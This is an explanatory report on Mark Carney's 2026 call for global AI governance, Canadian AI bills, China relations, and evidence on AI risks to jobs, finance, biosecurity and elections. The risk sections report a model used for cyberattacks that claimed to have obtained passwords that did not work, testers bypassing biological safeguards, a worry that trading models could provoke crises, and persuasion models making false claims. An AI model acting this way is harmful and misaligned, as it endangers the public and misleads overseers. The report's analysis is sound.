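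It is doubtful whether the clause would have made a difference in February. A user who describes a scenario of gun violence has not necessarily expressed an intention to act on it, and a user who sees a helpline number can close the window. On DLA Piper's reading, operators would have to publish safety plans and statistics but would not have to report individual incidents. The commission could issue guidance on when services should contact the police, according to GALA, an alliance of advertising lawyers. Guidance is weaker than a duty, but operators may find it hard to ignore when it comes from a regulator that can fine them.

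Two AI safety advocates called the bill a good first step, rdnewsNOW (2026) reported. One of them, the computer scientist Kevin Leyton-Brown, wanted Ottawa to go further against chatbots that flatter their users. Geist's *Has the Government Read Its Own Bill?* (2026) noted that the House of Commons heritage committee planned to open hearings in the week of 16 November, the week Carney spent in Shenzhen. By 5 December the committee had one day of testimony left and expected to consider amendments in the new year, according to MediaPolicy.ca's *The Safe Social Media Act is primed for amendments* (2026). The governing Liberals have a majority and can pass the bill, but most of its details depend on unwritten regulations. DLA Piper expects some provisions to take years to come into force.

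Tumbler Ridge also shows a limit of incident sharing between governments. One American company held the information that might have helped, and governments cannot share information that none of them has. Countries that want to share lessons from AI incidents first need a way to learn about those incidents from the companies.

### The strategy of June 2026

Carney had launched the national strategy, AI for All, at a Toronto hospital on 4 June, six days before Miller introduced the bill. The strategy includes more than C$2 billion in spending, according to Global Government Forum's *Canada publishes new national AI strategy with focus on trust and sovereignty* (2026). Most of its targets are economic. The government wants 60% of businesses to use AI by 2034, up from 12%, and hopes for 250,000 new jobs by 2031.

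The Government of Canada's *Canada's National Artificial Intelligence Strategy* (2026) treats safety as a condition for reaching those targets. It cites an international study that ranked Canada 42nd of 47 countries for trust in AI, and notes that half of Canadians regard AI as a threat to humanity. It argues that people won't use what they don't trust, so rules speed up adoption. This may be true of rules on privacy and scams, which customers notice, but it is a weaker reason for guarding against a rare catastrophe, because people may happily adopt a system whose worst dangers they have never seen.

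The strategy gives the AI Safety Institute another C$50 million, matching its initial funding, to track emerging risks, do research and evaluate models openly. This is at most 2.5% of the strategy's spending, and the same amount the government set aside to help artists and other creators use AI. Carney announced C$700 million for a fund that gives smaller companies access to computing power. The government also promised to certify trustworthy AI products and to work with frontier developers against threats to national security and computer systems.

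The strategy lists "monitoring and reporting on AI incidents" among the ways to let people know which systems are safe, but none of the actions listed with it sets up a reporting scheme or specifies who would have to report. When Carney suggested incident reporting to other countries in Shenzhen in November, his government had endorsed the idea in principle but had not yet set up a system for it.

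Solomon introduced a second bill, C-36, on 15 June to replace a privacy law more than 25 years old. The bill would regulate automated decisions about people and add data protection to the new digital commission's responsibilities. The law firm Gowling WLG notes that it contains no separate AI statute, and the AI Governance Tracker records that it revives C-27's privacy reforms without AIDA. In September, Solomon promised that the combined regulator would have "teeth" (Nichols, 2026, *AI minister affirms Canada will have tech super-regulator "with teeth"*).

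*Canada tables Bill C-36* (DLA Piper, 2026) describes how Ottawa had replaced AIDA's single law with targeted legislation. This lets Parliament act on a known harm without first defining a dangerous AI system, and a law about chatbots does not burden a firm that uses AI to map soil. But neither bill deals with a frontier model that helps someone make a pathogen or escapes its developer's control. For those dangers, Canada relies on the institute, its security agencies and the goodwill of companies that are nearly all foreign.

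### What Carney had said about AI before

Carney was concerned about the risks AI posed to markets and jobs before he entered politics. In November 2017, the Financial Stability Board, which he chaired, warned in a report on AI in finance that banks might come to depend on a few outside suppliers and use models that nobody could explain or audit. In a lecture in Dublin in September 2018, as governor of the Bank of England, he discussed the workers automation might displace and the training they would need.

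As prime minister, Carney at first spoke mostly about growth and independence. At the World Economic Forum in Davos in January 2026, he said that Canada was cooperating on AI with like-minded democracies so that it would not have to choose between great powers and giant technology companies. He said more about the dangers when he launched the strategy in June. He listed deepfakes, unsafe chatbots, disinformation and threats to privacy, according to the transcript (Prime Minister of Canada, *Prime Minister Carney launches Canada's new national artificial intelligence strategy*). He quoted Pope Leo on the unprecedented power that AI gives humanity over itself. He also said that Canada depended heavily on foreign suppliers and that AI "could be weaponised against us". The American order to Anthropic eight days later gave that warning some support.

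In June, Carney proposed national laws, Canadian infrastructure and partnerships with allies, beginning with Germany. For the G7 summit in Évian, he wanted standards on child safety and cloud computing. He did not call for global rules, and he did not mention biological weapons or China.

He widened his approach in September, during a public argument over AI's dangers. The heads of some of the largest AI companies were calling for action, which Trump vehemently opposed (The Canadian Press, *As the debate over AI's safety rages on around the world*, 2026). Carney spoke to other leaders about setting up a new body, and Solomon followed up with his own counterparts (The Canadian Press, *AI minister says Canada working 'alongside' partners on AI safety*, 2026). In December, *AI minister says need for global tech stability board is urgent* (Karadeglija, 2026) reported that both men had been pushing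 for a global technology stability board. The name recalls the Financial Stability Board.

Carney had therefore made some of his Shenzhen points before. He had spoken in June of protecting democracy, and his government's strategy had said that technology and human dignity should advance together. His warning about biological danger and his demand for frameworks that would cover rivals as well as friends were not in the June speech. He seems to have added them between June and September, and in Shenzhen he could make the case to China in person.

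### From Gyeongju to Beijing

A year earlier such a conversation would have been hard to arrange. Relations had frozen in 2018, when Canadian police arrested a senior Chinese telecommunications executive in Vancouver on an American warrant and China detained two Canadians on espionage charges. In 2024 Canada matched an American tariff of 100% on Chinese electric vehicles, and China retaliated against Canadian farm produce and seafood. In July 2025 Carney announced a further 25% tariff on imports containing Chinese steel, and the next month Beijing imposed a 75.8% duty on canola, one of Canada's main crops, as TRT World's *Rules-based trade era is 'gone'* (2025) recounts.

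Carney and Xi met for 40 minutes in Gyeongju on 31 October 2025, on the sidelines of the APEC summit where Xi promoted his world AI organisation. It was the first formal meeting between the two countries' leaders since 2017. Carney had not expected to win tariff cuts there. He told reporters he wanted to establish a relationship "at the highest level" because he thought change in the Chinese system depended on it, according to paNOW's *Carney says China doesn't grasp concern over issues of foreign interference* (2025). The premiers of Saskatchewan and Manitoba, where farmers had lost sales, welcomed the meeting.

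The two leaders agreed on a strategic partnership in Beijing on 16 January 2026. Canada cut its tariff on Chinese electric vehicles from 100% to 6.1% for up to 49,000 cars a year, a limit that will rise over time. China cut its combined duties on canola seed from about 85% to 14.9%, according to EFE's *Llega Mark Carney a Shenzhen para la cumbre de la APEC* (2026). It also lowered tariffs on canola meal, peas, crab and lobster. The Canadian government says in *Prime Minister Carney advances Canada's strategic partnership with China* (Prime Minister of Canada, 2026) that by November Canada had regained access for more than 90% of the trade that the tariffs had hit, worth nearly C$7.5 billion. Early that month the two governments extended some of the relief for another two years, and in Shenzhen they added to it.

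The same government summary lists the partnership's purposes as stabilising trade, building clean energy industries and connecting the two peoples. AI is not among them, so Carney raised it through a channel he had opened for other reasons. The channel was useful for discussing AI because so many frontier developers are Chinese, but Carney risked damaging trade if he pressed Xi too hard.

### Trouble with Washington

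Canada was looking for new export markets because its largest, the United States, had become unreliable. The United States bought roughly three quarters of Canada's goods exports in 2024, and Trump then imposed tariffs on many of them. In October 2025 he broke off trade talks over a Canadian advertisement against tariffs, and Carney apologised for the advertisement. Carney aimed to double exports to countries other than the United States within ten years. After Canada's January deal with China, Trump threatened a 100% tariff on Canadian goods if Canada went further.

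The two governments were still negotiating over cars when Carney left for Asia. On 16 November, the day before he met Xi, he said in Phnom Penh that Canada could turn to European and Asian carmakers, including Chinese ones, if talks with Washington failed to preserve an integrated North American industry. EFE reported that he would require Chinese investors to build supply chains in Canada, respect its labour standards and do more than assemble imported parts. *Xi and Carney call for deeper ties* (2026), an Associated Press report published by ABC News, presented the meeting with Xi mainly as part of this search for alternatives.

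American officials could easily read a Canadian call for global AI rules, made in China that same week, as another step away from Washington. Carney was already promoting an international body in the September talks, well before the trip, which counts against that reading. Still, the timing made it harder for him to appear as a neutral go-between.

### The objection over foreign interference

Canadians had argued about the opening to China since January. Doug Ford, the premier of Ontario, where most of Canada's car industry is, complained that cheap Chinese vehicles would flood the market with no guarantee of investment in return. But before the Shenzhen trip, the main concern was foreign interference.

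In January 2025 a public inquiry had called China "the most active perpetrator of foreign interference" aimed at Canada's democratic institutions, as quoted in *Carney to raise interference concerns in talks with China's Xi* (Hürriyet Daily News). The inquiry found that Beijing had tried to meddle in some elections, but did not find that it had changed which party won. Shortly before the trip, Safeguard Defenders, a human rights group based in Spain, reported that China had expanded its illegal police stations abroad, including in Canada, and used them to watch and control emigrants.

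Carney answered on 10 November that meetings with Xi let him raise such matters "directly and frankly", and that he would do so. He said the economic partnership was deepening but had "clear guardrails" around the areas it covered, according to The Canadian Press' *Carney to raise issue of foreign interference with Chinese President Xi* (2026). The next day the Chinese government replied that it followed a principle of non-interference and had never had any interest in meddling, as AFP's *La Chine rejette des accusations d'ingérence du Canada avant l'APEC* (2026) reported. Carney had raised the same complaint in Gyeongju a year earlier and said afterwards that Beijing did not recognise how serious Canadians' concerns were.

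The objection matters for AI as well. The June strategy promised to protect elections from both AI-enabled misinformation and foreign interference, and Carney was now going to discuss AI with the government the inquiry had named as the worst offender. He had also indicated in 2025 that he would keep Trudeau's restrictions on Chinese investment in sensitive industries such as telecommunications, and AI is at least as sensitive. Canada could exchange warnings about dangerous biological uses of AI with China at fairly low risk, since both countries would suffer from an engineered disease. It would have much more reason to withhold details of how it detects disinformation, because a government that runs disinformation campaigns could use those details to avoid being caught.

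## What Carney said on 17 and 18 November

Carney came to Shenzhen at the end of a tour that included summits in Ireland, the Philippines and Cambodia, according to BNN Bloomberg's *6 takeaways from Carney’s tour of Asia, Ireland* (2026). He raised AI with Xi in private on 17 November and with reporters the next day. The Canadian government's summary of the talk with Xi records a shared intention to cooperate on AI governance, while the Chinese government's does not mention the subject.

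### The agreements of 17 November

Global News' *Carney meets with President Xi in Shenzhen, China ahead of APEC summit* (2026) reported that the two leaders met in the morning, for the second time in China that year. Wang Yi, who had called in October for talks on global AI rules, attended with other senior officials. The announced results were mostly about trade. China agreed to tariff relief on roughly C$400 million of Canadian exports, including frozen pork worth C$116 million and fish and seafood worth C$285 million. In exchange, Canada extended its tariff relief for some Chinese steel and aluminium by two years and added 32 categories of metal products that Canadian suppliers cannot provide in sufficient quantity.

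The news release from the Prime Minister of Canada also promised a trade mission to China in 2027, C$850,000 in scholarships for 850 Canadian students, and cooperation between the two countries' financial regulators and central banks. Carney said that the central banks had renewed a currency swap arrangement, EconoTimes reported. Canada also committed C$8 million to the China Council for International Cooperation on Environment and Development, an advisory body of Chinese and foreign experts. The announcements in the release do not include AI, for which Ottawa named no institution and set no date. Carney's quotation in the release is about travel, study and export orders for farmers, ranchers and fish harvesters.

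The timing may partly explain why the release left AI out. Ottawa published it at 11:18 a.m. Shenzhen time, so officials must have written most of it before the talks began. They could include a pork deal that negotiators had already finished, but a subject Carney chose to raise during the talks would more naturally go into a summary of the conversation.

*Carney tells Pacific Rim businesses that China’s growth a model for Canada* (2026), a Canadian Press report on BNN Bloomberg, nevertheless describes a partnership on AI as part of the day's announcement. The agency may have meant the AI passage in the Canadian summary of the talks. A partnership would normally suggest joint projects or investment, but Carney had earlier listed AI, critical minerals and defence as sectors closed to Chinese investors. A promise to talk about governance is compatible with that ban, but a commercial partnership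 would be much harder to reconcile with it.

### Two readouts of one conversation

Governments publish their own summaries, called readouts, of meetings between leaders. They don't need the other side's approval for the text, and they tend to leave out whatever is awkward or unimportant to them.

According to EconoTimes' summary of the Canadian readout, Xi and Carney recognised AI's potential and risks and supported safe, responsible development through international cooperation and dialogue. They would also strengthen cooperation on global AI governance. Supporting safe, responsible development required no concession from either leader, since Chen Xu announced a consensus on safe and responsible AI among all 21 APEC members the same day. The plan to strengthen cooperation was more specific to the two countries, but it came without a coordinating body or a timetable.

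The Chinese readout has much less about AI. The Chinese Embassy in Sierra Leone's *President Xi Jinping Meets with Canadian Prime Minister Mark Carney* (2026) mentions it once, between agricultural products and tourism in a list of fields where Carney wanted closer cooperation. The text does not mention AI's risks, rules for AI or WAICO. Xi listed the green economy, e-commerce and the digital economy as new fields for cooperation. The digital economy can include AI, but he spoke of it in terms of mutual benefit and did not mention safety. Xinhua's *Xi says improvement, development of China-Canada relations right choice* (2026) gives nearly the same account.

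Two phrases in the Chinese text are easy to mistake for references to AI governance. Xi proposed that the two countries help build "a more just and equitable global governance system", but he meant the international order as a whole and mentioned the United Nations and world trade in the same sentence. The Global Governance Initiative, a diplomatic programme he launched in September 2025, has the same broad scope. Carney's wish to "share experience in governance" uses a stock phrase in Chinese diplomacy for exchanging ideas on how to run a country.

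Both readouts show that AI came up, and the Chinese one attributes the subject to Carney, but only the Canadian one records any agreement about governing it. The Canadian version may still be accurate. Xi had been calling for global AI governance for more than a year, so his officials had no obvious reason to conceal a G7 prime minister's interest in it. They may have been saving the subject for Xi's own appearance at the summit, or have thought the promise too general to mention. Alternatively, Carney may have explained his ideas, Xi answered politely, and Canadian officials reported this as a shared intention. The practical difference is small, because even the Canadian wording commits China to nothing that anyone could check.

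### The speech to business leaders

On 18 November Carney spoke at the APEC CEO Summit, a two-day meeting of executives that runs alongside the leaders' summit. He said that Shenzhen's growth from a fishing village into a huge technology centre showed what people could achieve by cutting red tape and building fast, and that Canadians should learn from China's economic growth. CRI's *Mark Carney* (2026), from the Italian service of China's state broadcaster, repeated the praise under a headline crediting Shenzhen's success to openness, innovation and cooperation.

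Carney's praise for cutting red tape is compatible with his call for AI governance, since a government can approve buildings quickly and still want to know which AI systems have failed. But the combination is slightly awkward, and an American official who thinks regulation stifles innovation could quote the speech against him. His choice of Shenzhen as an example is more open to criticism. The city grew quickly partly because residents, courts and newspapers had little power to delay what officials wanted to build, though Carney was not proposing to copy that part of the system.

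### The news conference

Carney also spoke to reporters that day, partly in French and largely about the limits of his opening to China. He said Ottawa tried to make clear to Beijing which parts of the Canadian economy were open to investment and which were not. He called Canada's trade with China "quite modest" compared with its trade with many other countries. He said the degree of openness depended on shared values such as press freedom, which the European Union has and some other places lack. His government, he said, had first stabilised the relationship with China and was now opening it gradually.

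Carney said that discussions with China had focused more on guarding against economic and biosecurity risks, according to BNN Bloomberg. He was probably answering a question about how Canada could cooperate with China on AI while keeping Chinese investors out of the industry. He then said, "The absence of any global governance around AI is an enormous risk." He added that he had used his talks with Xi the day before to "share our views on a model for how this governance can be developed". By "model" he meant a design for institutions or rules, not an AI system.

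The word "any" makes the first statement too strong if taken literally. The UN's Global Dialogue, the G7's voluntary reporting framework and WAICO already existed, and Canada had signed a Council of Europe treaty on AI, human rights and democracy in February 2025. Carney presumably meant that nothing existed that could deal with the dangers he had in mind. That is defensible, since none of these arrangements gives countries a working way to learn about each other's serious AI failures.

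The Guardian's other quotation from him is only the words "past time", and EconoTimes paraphrases the rest of the sentence as being about developing governance frameworks. The quotation shows that he wanted work to begin soon, but not how strong he thought the frameworks should be.

Reports differ on which risks Carney named. The Canadian Press mentions economic and biosecurity risks, the two he linked to his discussions with China. Euronews and EconoTimes add risks to democracy and human dignity. Carney may have discussed the first two with Beijing and named the others as part of his wider case for governance. That division would have been sensible, because the two governments share an interest in preventing a financial crash or an engineered disease but disagree about elections and what a state may do to its citizens.

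Euronews wrote of "biohazard" risks, and EconoTimes wrote of "biosecurity". A biohazard is a dangerous organism or toxin, and biosecurity is protection against its theft, release or misuse. Both words fit the fear that AI could help someone make or spread a disease, although Carney does not explain in his quoted remarks how this might happen.

The reported list does not include cyberattacks or systems that escape human control. Loss of control is the more surprising omission, because Xi had raised it in Shanghai in July and *Qiushi* had just published its warning about it. The subject would have been easier to discuss with Chinese officials than at almost any time before. Carney may have avoided it because it sounds speculative to many voters, or he may have been giving examples rather than a complete list. His government had not dismissed the danger, since it had signed a declaration about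 it nine days earlier.

Carney spoke of governance, which need not involve law, but headlines made his remarks sound more like a demand for law. Euronews' English summary connected the risks with "unregulated" AI, and its German edition wrote about missing global rules. The Spanish title of Euronews' *APEC* (2026) includes the question "Who controls AI?" None of this wording is from his quoted remarks. The difference became important the next day, when Trump rejected global regulation, because anyone who had read only the headlines would have thought the two men had directly contradicted each other.

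### The model he described to Xi

Carney's quoted remarks do not describe the model he presented to Xi. It was most likely the technology stability board that he and Solomon had been promoting to other governments. If he meant the board to resemble the Financial Stability Board, to which the United States and China both belong, he could have told Xi that Chinese officials already knew this kind of institution and had found it tolerable.

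Another candidate is the declaration that Canada signed on 9 November with Bahrain, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) also lists ten companies as signatories, among them Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft and the Canadian developer Cohere, along with LawZero, Yoshua Bengio's AI safety organisation. The signatories agreed to create a common framework for evaluating frontier models and managing their risks. They wanted it to focus on loss of control and on dangerous misuse, including cyberattacks and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

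The signatories promised to publish the non-sensitive results of their evaluations in a standard format, so that governments could compare them. They also promised to set up a public repository, which could hold stress-test results and protocols for red-teaming, in which testers try to make a model behave dangerously. They supported independent external evaluation and compliance with safety standards that national authorities set or recognise. They called for immediate results in areas including incident reporting.

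The declaration overlaps with what Carney suggested in Shenzhen but goes further, because common tests and outside evaluators would reveal much more about a company's models than occasional accident reports. The original signatories did not include the United States, China or any Chinese company. The text remained open to others, so Carney could have invited Xi to join, but nothing in his quoted remarks suggests that he did. If he wanted a first step that Beijing might accept, he had good reason to ask for less than he had just asked of friendly governments and companies.

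### Two starting points

Carney suggested that countries could start cooperating by developing ways to monitor AI and sharing lessons from incidents, according to EconoTimes' paraphrase of an AFP report. The exact wording may not be Carney's. "Monitoring AI" could mean that governments watch what new models can do, how people use them or what harm they cause. Each would need different information, and developers would be much more reluctant to disclose the abilities of an unreleased model than to confirm an accident that newspapers had already reported. An "incident" could be a death, a financial loss or a dangerous failure that someone caught in time.

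EconoTimes noted that AFP did not identify who would organise the work or explain how countries would take part. In his reported remarks, Carney also did not say whether the arrangement would be binding, whether companies would have to supply information or who would pay. He evidently expected these first steps to lead to something larger, since he called for frameworks and presented Xi with a model for them. However, he did not connect the steps to the model in the quoted news conference remarks.

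Several bodies could have taken on the work. Britain planned to make AI central to its 2027 G20 presidency and to pursue shared principles and standards, EconoTimes reported. The G20 includes the United States, China, India and the European Union, so it would bring in more of the important governments than APEC could. The UN would bring in nearly everyone, while the group that signed the Paris declaration could probably start sooner. Choosing a body in Shenzhen would have required Carney to decide whether to wait for the United States and China or begin without them. Leaving the choice open allowed more governments to respond favourably, but required none of them to act next.

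Carney's reported remarks contain no endorsement of WAICO, and Canada had not joined it. The text from the Chinese Embassy in Sierra Leone is some further evidence that he did not endorse it in private either. The text mentions his congratulations on China's year as APEC host and his view that the summit's theme was "forward-looking and strategic", so it would very probably have mentioned any praise for China's new AI organisation too. He is also not reported to have called for a treaty or a pause in AI development. He did not compare the absence of governance to any particular past disaster or set a deadline for ending it, and his two suggestions would have let companies continue building frontier models while governments learned more about them.

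## The evidence for the risks he named

Some of the harms on Carney's list are already happening. People make sexual deepfakes of real women and children, foreign governments use chatbots to write propaganda, and AI has begun to reduce hiring in a few industries. No attacker is publicly known to have used AI to make a dangerous pathogen. Some real dangers may not need international rules, because a country's own laws may be enough to deal with them.

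### Jobs

When employers find that software can do much of a team's work, they more often stop replacing people who leave than dismiss anyone. Young people looking for a first job then bear most of the loss, and they don't appear in layoff counts.

The most quoted count comes from economists at the investment bank Goldman Sachs. *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that they found 208,000 corporate layoffs attributed to AI between May 2023 and October 2026. They included only cuts that companies publicly attributed to AI, so the figure misses hiring freezes and teams that shrink as people leave. It may also include cuts that had other causes, because executives would rather cite new technology to investors than admit they lost customers. The number is small for an economy the size of America's. Employers there laid off 1.6 million people in September 2026, so the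 AI total for three and a half years equals about four days of layoffs at that rate.

The monthly figures have also fallen. The outplacement firm Challenger, Gray & Christmas recorded 38,579 announced job cuts blamed on AI in May 2026, about 40% of that month's total, but only 1,265 in October. Goldman separately estimated that, as of June, AI's overall effect was to reduce employment in the affected industries by about 11,000 jobs a month, a figure that tries to include jobs employers never filled. The bank also estimated that construction jobs linked to data centres were 319,000 above their normal trend, although those jobs end when the buildings are finished, and few people laid off from work such as graphic design will move into them.

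American unemployment stood at 4.0% in November 2026, HRD America reported. Employers cut 6,000 jobs that month, though forecasters had expected them to add 90,000. But new claims for unemployment benefit had averaged 195,000 a week in early November, the lowest on record, according to Lichtenberg's *The AI layoff wave never arrived in 2026* (2026). Finding a job had become harder, even though few workers were losing theirs.

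Payroll data on young workers give better evidence that AI is part of the reason. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2025), in *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, used ADP payroll records covering millions of Americans to compare occupations by how much of their work AI can do. After the spread of ChatGPT, employment among workers aged 22 to 25 in the most exposed occupations fell by 13% relative to the least exposed. Older workers in the same occupations did not see the same fall. The researchers controlled for shocks that hit a whole company at once, which rules out some other explanations. By August 2026, researchers at Stanford put the shortfall at about 19%, according to Faisal (2026), in *Goldman Sachs Counts 208,000 AI-Linked Layoffs Since 2023*. However, exposure to AI was not assigned at random, and software companies were cutting back over the same years because interest rates had risen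 and they had overhired during the pandemic.

Goldman's economists expect larger losses later, and one of them, Joseph Briggs, estimates that AI could displace up to 9% of American workers, mostly during recessions. The share of Americans in routine jobs such as clerk and machine operator fell in the downturns of the early 1980s, 2001, 2008 and 2020, and never recovered. Workers who lose a job exposed to AI already take about five weeks longer to find another, and those aged 35 and over do worst, according to Lichtenberg (2026), in *Goldman says AI layoffs are starting to leave a 'long-lasting' scar*.

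Sceptics reply that people have predicted mass unemployment from AI for several years and it hasn't happened. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, said in May 2025 that AI could push American unemployment to 10–20% within one to five years. The political writer Richard Hanania found almost no movement towards that level, and suggested that managers keep staff because they want company, loyalty and someone to share the blame. Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton, thinks that checking and supervising AI's output will take up much of the time it saves. *Employment Data Now Showing Signs of AI Taking Human Jobs* (Wilkins, 2026) cites a report by the analytics company ActivTrak that people who use AI at work put in 90 minutes more a day than those who don't, though busy people may be quicker to try it. These arguments help explain why mass unemployment hasn't happened so far, but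 they are weaker as predictions. Amodei's five years run until 2030, and a model that can finish a day's work unaided needs much less supervision than the chatbots of 2023.

International rules would do little for most of these workers. National governments run unemployment insurance, retraining and the tax system, so they can help displaced workers without an international agreement. Outsourcing is a partial exception. Call centres and similar businesses employ nearly two million people in the Philippines, an APEC member, and an American company that automates its customer service can eliminate jobs there without breaking any Philippine law. Even in this case, money for new industries would probably help more than a rule about AI.

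### Financial instability

AI could damage the financial system through a cyberattack or through trading. In the first case, an attacker uses a model to find an unknown flaw in software that many banks run, then breaks into one bank, and payments stop. Customers of other banks hear that their bank uses the same software, and some withdraw their money. In the second case, many funds rely on a few similar models, which recommend the same sales after bad news. Prices fall, which leads the models to recommend more selling.

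The Financial Stability Board described both dangers in a November 2024 report on AI. The Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee warned in April 2025 that firms might take increasingly similar positions and so make a shock worse. It also raised the possibility that a trading model might learn that crises are profitable and act to bring them about. Both bodies based their warnings on reasoning about how markets work, and neither claimed to have observed a crisis caused by AI.

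The evidence on cyberattacks has become much stronger since then. Anthropic reported in November 2025 that a group it believed to be sponsored by the Chinese state had used its Claude model against about 30 organisations, including financial institutions. Anthropic estimated that the model did 80% to 90% of the work, with people stepping in for a few decisions. Only a small number of the attacks succeeded, and the model sometimes reported obtaining passwords that did not work.

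Britain's AI Security Institute tested Anthropic's Mythos in April 2026 on a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, which would take a skilled person about 20 hours. The model completed the whole attack in three of ten attempts, which no earlier model had done. The simulated network had no defenders watching it, whereas a large bank's would. Still, the Bank of Canada's governor, Tiff Macklem, took the model seriously. He said that month that financial systems had to "come to grips" with AI risks (Global News, *Global financial systems must 'come to grips' with AI risks*, 2026), and acknowledged that nobody yet knew the model's full implications.

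An experiment by two economists gives some reason to doubt the fear about trading. In *Financial Stability Implications of Generative AI*, Hansen and Lee (2025) repeated classic laboratory studies of herding with language models in place of human traders. Each trader in such studies receives some private information about an asset and can see what others have bought or sold. The models relied mostly on their private information and followed the crowd less than people had. But when told to maximise profit, they could be led to herd when herding was profitable. The experiments also gave each model its own information. If many real funds send the same news to the same model, they may all sell together without copying one another.

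Defenders can use the same models as attackers, and a bank that finds its flaws first is safer than before. But it needs access to a good enough model, and under the American order of June 2026, foreign banks could not count on that access, whatever their own governments wanted.

Finance is the economic risk where international cooperation would help most. Banks lend to one another across borders and buy software from the same suppliers, so a crisis in one country can spread to another even if the second country's supervisor does everything right. Governments could also build on an existing arrangement, because American, Chinese and Canadian supervisors already meet at the Financial Stability Board.

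### Biohazard

Someone who wanted to cause an epidemic would have to plan the work, obtain materials, carry out difficult laboratory procedures, and release the result without being caught or infected first. Most people who might try this lack the training. The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo had money and trained scientists in the early 1990s, but its biological attacks still failed. The worry is that an AI model could supply some of the missing expertise, especially by explaining why an experiment failed, for which a beginner would otherwise need an experienced colleague.

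AI models now do very well on written tests of such knowledge. *Virology Capabilities Test* (Götting, Medeiros and colleagues, 2025) contains questions about practical laboratory problems that are hard to answer by searching the internet. Expert virologists averaged 22% on questions in their own specialities, and OpenAI's o3 model scored 44%. However, a person who gets good advice may not be able to carry it out.

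Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) tested this directly in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. They randomly assigned 153 people with little laboratory experience to use either AI models and the internet or the internet alone. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, participants attempted harmless laboratory tasks of the kind needed for work with viruses. About 5% of the group with AI completed the core set of tasks, compared with about 7% of the group without it, a difference that chance could easily explain.

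This result is only somewhat reassuring. Only nine people across both groups completed the core tasks, so the trial could have missed a fairly large benefit from AI. The group with AI did better on four of the five tasks, though none of those differences was statistically significant either. When the researchers pooled the tasks, they estimated that AI made success about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from somewhat less likely to more than twice as likely. The trial also used models from mid-2025, and much stronger ones have appeared since.

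Beginners gain far more from AI in work that needs only a computer. Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, gave beginners up to 13 hours on the longest problems and found that those with AI were about four times as accurate as those with only the internet. The beginners with AI also beat experts on three of the four sets of problems that had expert scores. Together, the two experiments suggest that by 2025 AI had made it much easier for beginners to work out what to do, but had helped comparatively little with the laboratory work itself. The difficulty of that work could offer less protection if models get better at guiding people through it, or if more laboratories let customers order experiments that robots perform.

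Laboratories began to apply stricter safeguards in 2025, before they had proof that their models were dangerous. Anthropic did so in May with Claude Opus 4, after a small trial in which people with the model scored 63% on a planning exercise, compared with 25% for people with only the internet. The company uses separate programs to block questions and answers that show signs of weapons work, and it tightened security against theft of the model. In July, OpenAI adopted similar protections for an agent that it thought might give meaningful help to beginners. OpenAI also monitors accounts and can ban users.

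These safeguards slow misuse but do not prevent it. Britain's AI Security Institute reported in December 2025 that its testers had bypassed the safeguards of every system they examined. For biological misuse, this took about ten minutes with one model and more than seven hours with another released six months later. In Zhang and colleagues' experiment, nearly 90% of participants with AI said they had little difficulty getting sensitive biological information despite the safeguards. Refusing every question about viruses would stop more attackers, but it would also hinder vaccine developers.

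Openly published models are the hardest case, because their developers cannot monitor them and users can retrain them to remove their refusals. The best such models are Chinese and only some months behind the leading closed ones. An American or Canadian law on safeguards therefore protects against their misuse only if Chinese developers apply similar safeguards. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) removed dangerous biological material from a model's training text. The model learned little about the subject, was hard to retrain on it, and lost almost none of its general ability. The method does not help if someone can give the model the missing documents, and it works only if developers everywhere choose to use it.

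Governments can also act outside AI. Companies that make DNA to order can check each order for dangerous sequences and ask who the customer is, but most countries don't require them to, and a buyer refused by one supplier can try another abroad. A team led by Microsoft researchers found that AI design tools could create a weakness in the software used for these checks. The team told suppliers and governments privately, helped them improve the software, and published its findings in *Science* in October 2025, only after most suppliers had made the improvements. Some gaps remained, but this is a rare example of people in several countries fixing an AI danger without a treaty before anyone exploited it.

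The case for international action is stronger here than for any other risk Carney named, because diseases spread between countries. The existing law is weak because the Biological Weapons Convention, which has banned biological weapons since 1975, has no inspectors. The United States rejected a draft inspection system in 2001, partly because it doubted that inspectors would catch violations. But Trump told the UN General Assembly in September 2025 that he would lead an effort to enforce the convention with the help of an AI verification system. A government that rejects global rules for AI might therefore accept cooperation on AI and disease if it were presented as arms control.

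### Democracy

AI can influence an election by persuading voters in conversation or by helping propagandists produce more convincing fakes at lower cost. Conversation may matter more because a chatbot can ask voters what worries them and answer their objections, while a television advertisement presents the same argument to everyone.

One of the best experiments on whether AI can persuade voters involved Carney's own election. *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues* (Lin, Czarnek and colleagues, *Nature*, December 2025) reports that 1,530 Canadians each talked with an AI model before the federal election of April 2025. The model argued for either Carney or his Conservative opponent, Pierre Poilievre, and voters who had opposed the candidate it argued for moved about ten percentage points towards him. The effect was similar among 2,118 Poles before their presidential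 election, but smaller among 2,306 Americans in 2024. In the American experiment, a model that argued for Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards her on a 100-point scale, about four times the typical effect of political advertisements measured in earlier American elections.

The models persuaded people mainly with facts and evidence, and became much less persuasive when the researchers forbade them to use facts. Some of the claims they presented as facts were false. In all three countries, models arguing for the right-wing candidate made more false claims than models arguing for the left-wing one, although nobody had told them to lie.

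*The levers of political persuasion with conversational artificial intelligence* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), published in *Science* the same day, examines what makes a model persuasive. Nearly 77,000 British adults discussed 707 political issues with 19 models, and the researchers checked more than 466,000 of the models' claims. Training models further for persuasion made them up to 51% more persuasive, and better instructions made them up to 27% more persuasive. Adapting the argument to each person's characteristics added very little. The changes that made models more persuasive also tended to make them less accurate, apparently because a model that makes more claims runs out of true ones.

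When the researchers questioned some participants again a month later, 36% to 42% of the original change remained. Small open models trained to persuade could be about as effective as much larger ones, so a propagandist would not need access to the most advanced systems.

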